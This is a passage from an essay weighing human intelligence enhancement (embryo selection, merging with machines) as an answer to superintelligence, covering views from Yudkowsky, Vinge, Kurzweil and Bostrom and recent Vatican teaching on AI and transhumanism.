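Yudkowsky would rather make humans more intelligent than build intelligent machines, for a related reason. An enhanced person would start with human feelings and loyalties, which nobody knows how to put into an AI system. Vinge was less sure that enhanced humans would be safer. He wrote that humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an amplified human one. He also asked how much fellow feeling a mind could have for the person it once was after growing for thousands of years.

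Whether enhanced humans would keep human values probably depends on how far the enhancement goes. A child who gained ten IQ points would be well within the range of people alive today, and there is no reason to expect strange values. But with Kurzweil's millionfold expansion, nearly all of a person's thinking would take place in artificial neurons, and getting those neurons to serve the person's original values would be the alignment problem again.

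### Who would get access

Vinge feared that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Current prices give some reason for this fear, since testing costs $50,000 on top of the cost of IVF. Transhumanists answer that society should spread the benefits rather than forbid them, but they disagree about how. The libertarian branch relied on free markets, while the sociologist James Hughes wants governments to regulate enhancement for safety and make it available to everyone. Israel already pays for most of its citizens' IVF, so a public programme is at least conceivable.

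Bostrom distinguishes benefits that depend on having more of a trait than other people from benefits that don't, which helps to decide which enhancements deserve public money. Extra height is mainly useful to people who are taller than others, so nobody would gain an advantage if everyone grew ten centimetres. A stronger immune system benefits a person regardless of how healthy others are, and also protects the people nearby. Intelligence has both kinds of benefit, because it helps people win places at selective universities at others' expense but also helps them develop cures that everyone can use.

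Even a modest average gain in IQ could greatly increase the share of people with very high scores. If a whole generation gained ten points and the spread stayed the same, the share with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 0.13 to 0.98 per cent, more than sevenfold. But only a small minority of parents use IVF, so the effect of embryo selection would be far smaller for decades.

### Whether enhanced people could keep pace with machines

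Timing is the most serious problem with human enhancement as an answer to superintelligence. A child born in 2027 from a selected embryo would turn 25 in 2052. AI would already outperform top professionals by then, even on the cautious median forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts.

Yudkowsky wants to halt AI development, and he and Soares suggest using the time to make some people intelligent enough to solve alignment. This plan is consistent, but a ban would have to hold for a generation or more, and it would get harder to enforce as AI methods improved. Enhancing adults would be quicker, but nobody can yet safely alter the many genes involved across an adult brain.

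Kurzweil would avoid a race between people and machines by merging the two. But the biological part of the merged system would stay slow. If the artificial part needs the brain's approval before acting, the system moves at the brain's speed and loses to a machine that needs no approval. If it acts without approval, the human contributes very little, as a human partner now does to a chess program. Someone might still prefer merging to being left out, and in a 2017 essay Altman called it probably the best case. But as a way of keeping people in charge, it has the same weakness as Licklider's human-computer partnership, which Licklider himself expected to end.

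### The Vatican on machines and transhumanism

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), issued by two departments of Pope Francis's administration, discusses AGI and superintelligence by name. It argues that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, and that even an AGI that appeared truly intelligent would only be carrying out functions. It says the danger to humanity's survival "demands serious attention", but treats deliberate misuse by people as more pressing. It also warns that treating AI as a being greater than ourselves is idolatry, and says AI should complement human intelligence without replacing it. It does not call for a ban on superintelligence.

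The Vatican was firmer on enhancement. It accused transhumanists of treating the body as an obstacle, when Christians believe that a person is an inseparable unity of body and soul. This accusation fits Kurzweil's hopes better than it fits the wish for a healthier old age. The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) separates transhumanism from posthumanism, which denies that there is a human form worth preserving and blurs the line between people and machines. The commission calls the transhumanist hope of defeating death by technology naive and arrogant.

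Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), makes the fullest religious case against transhumanism. He accepts technology that relieves suffering but objects to the vision behind enhancement, for two main reasons. First, if people come to see humans as something to perfect or surpass, they will more easily regard some lives as less worthy. Second, people often learn compassion through limits such as illness, failure and old age, so "humanity flourishes not despite limitations, but often through them". He adds that Christians do hope to become "more than human", but through God's grace.

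Eugenics is good evidence for Leo XIV's first reason, though teachers and doctors also try to improve people without thinking less of those they cannot help. His second reason has a difficulty, which he partly recognizes. Illness can teach compassion, but nobody concludes from this that hospitals should cure fewer patients. He therefore has to distinguish relieving suffering from escaping human limits, and a drug that slowed ageing would do both. Embryo selection raises a separate problem for the Church, because Leo XIV holds that the right to life begins at conception, and parents who choose one embryo in ten usually freeze or discard the rest.

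Some Christians are transhumanists, though. *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, a Christian transhumanist's response to the encyclical, singles out the question of what these technologies will do to "uplift the least among us", which is similar to Hughes's question about access.

The encyclical is less specific about machines than the earlier document. Leo XIV wants independent oversight, sometimes a slower pace, and an end to the race for ever more powerful algorithms. He also argues that aligning AI with human values is not enough if a few people decide which values count. But he does not discuss AGI or superintelligence. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* criticised him for this, arguing that he ignored the companies' ambition to create something more like a new species than a tool. Leo XIV writes that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". Taken literally, that rules out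 superintelligent machines as well as enhanced humans, but he uses it only to reject transhumanism and posthumanism.
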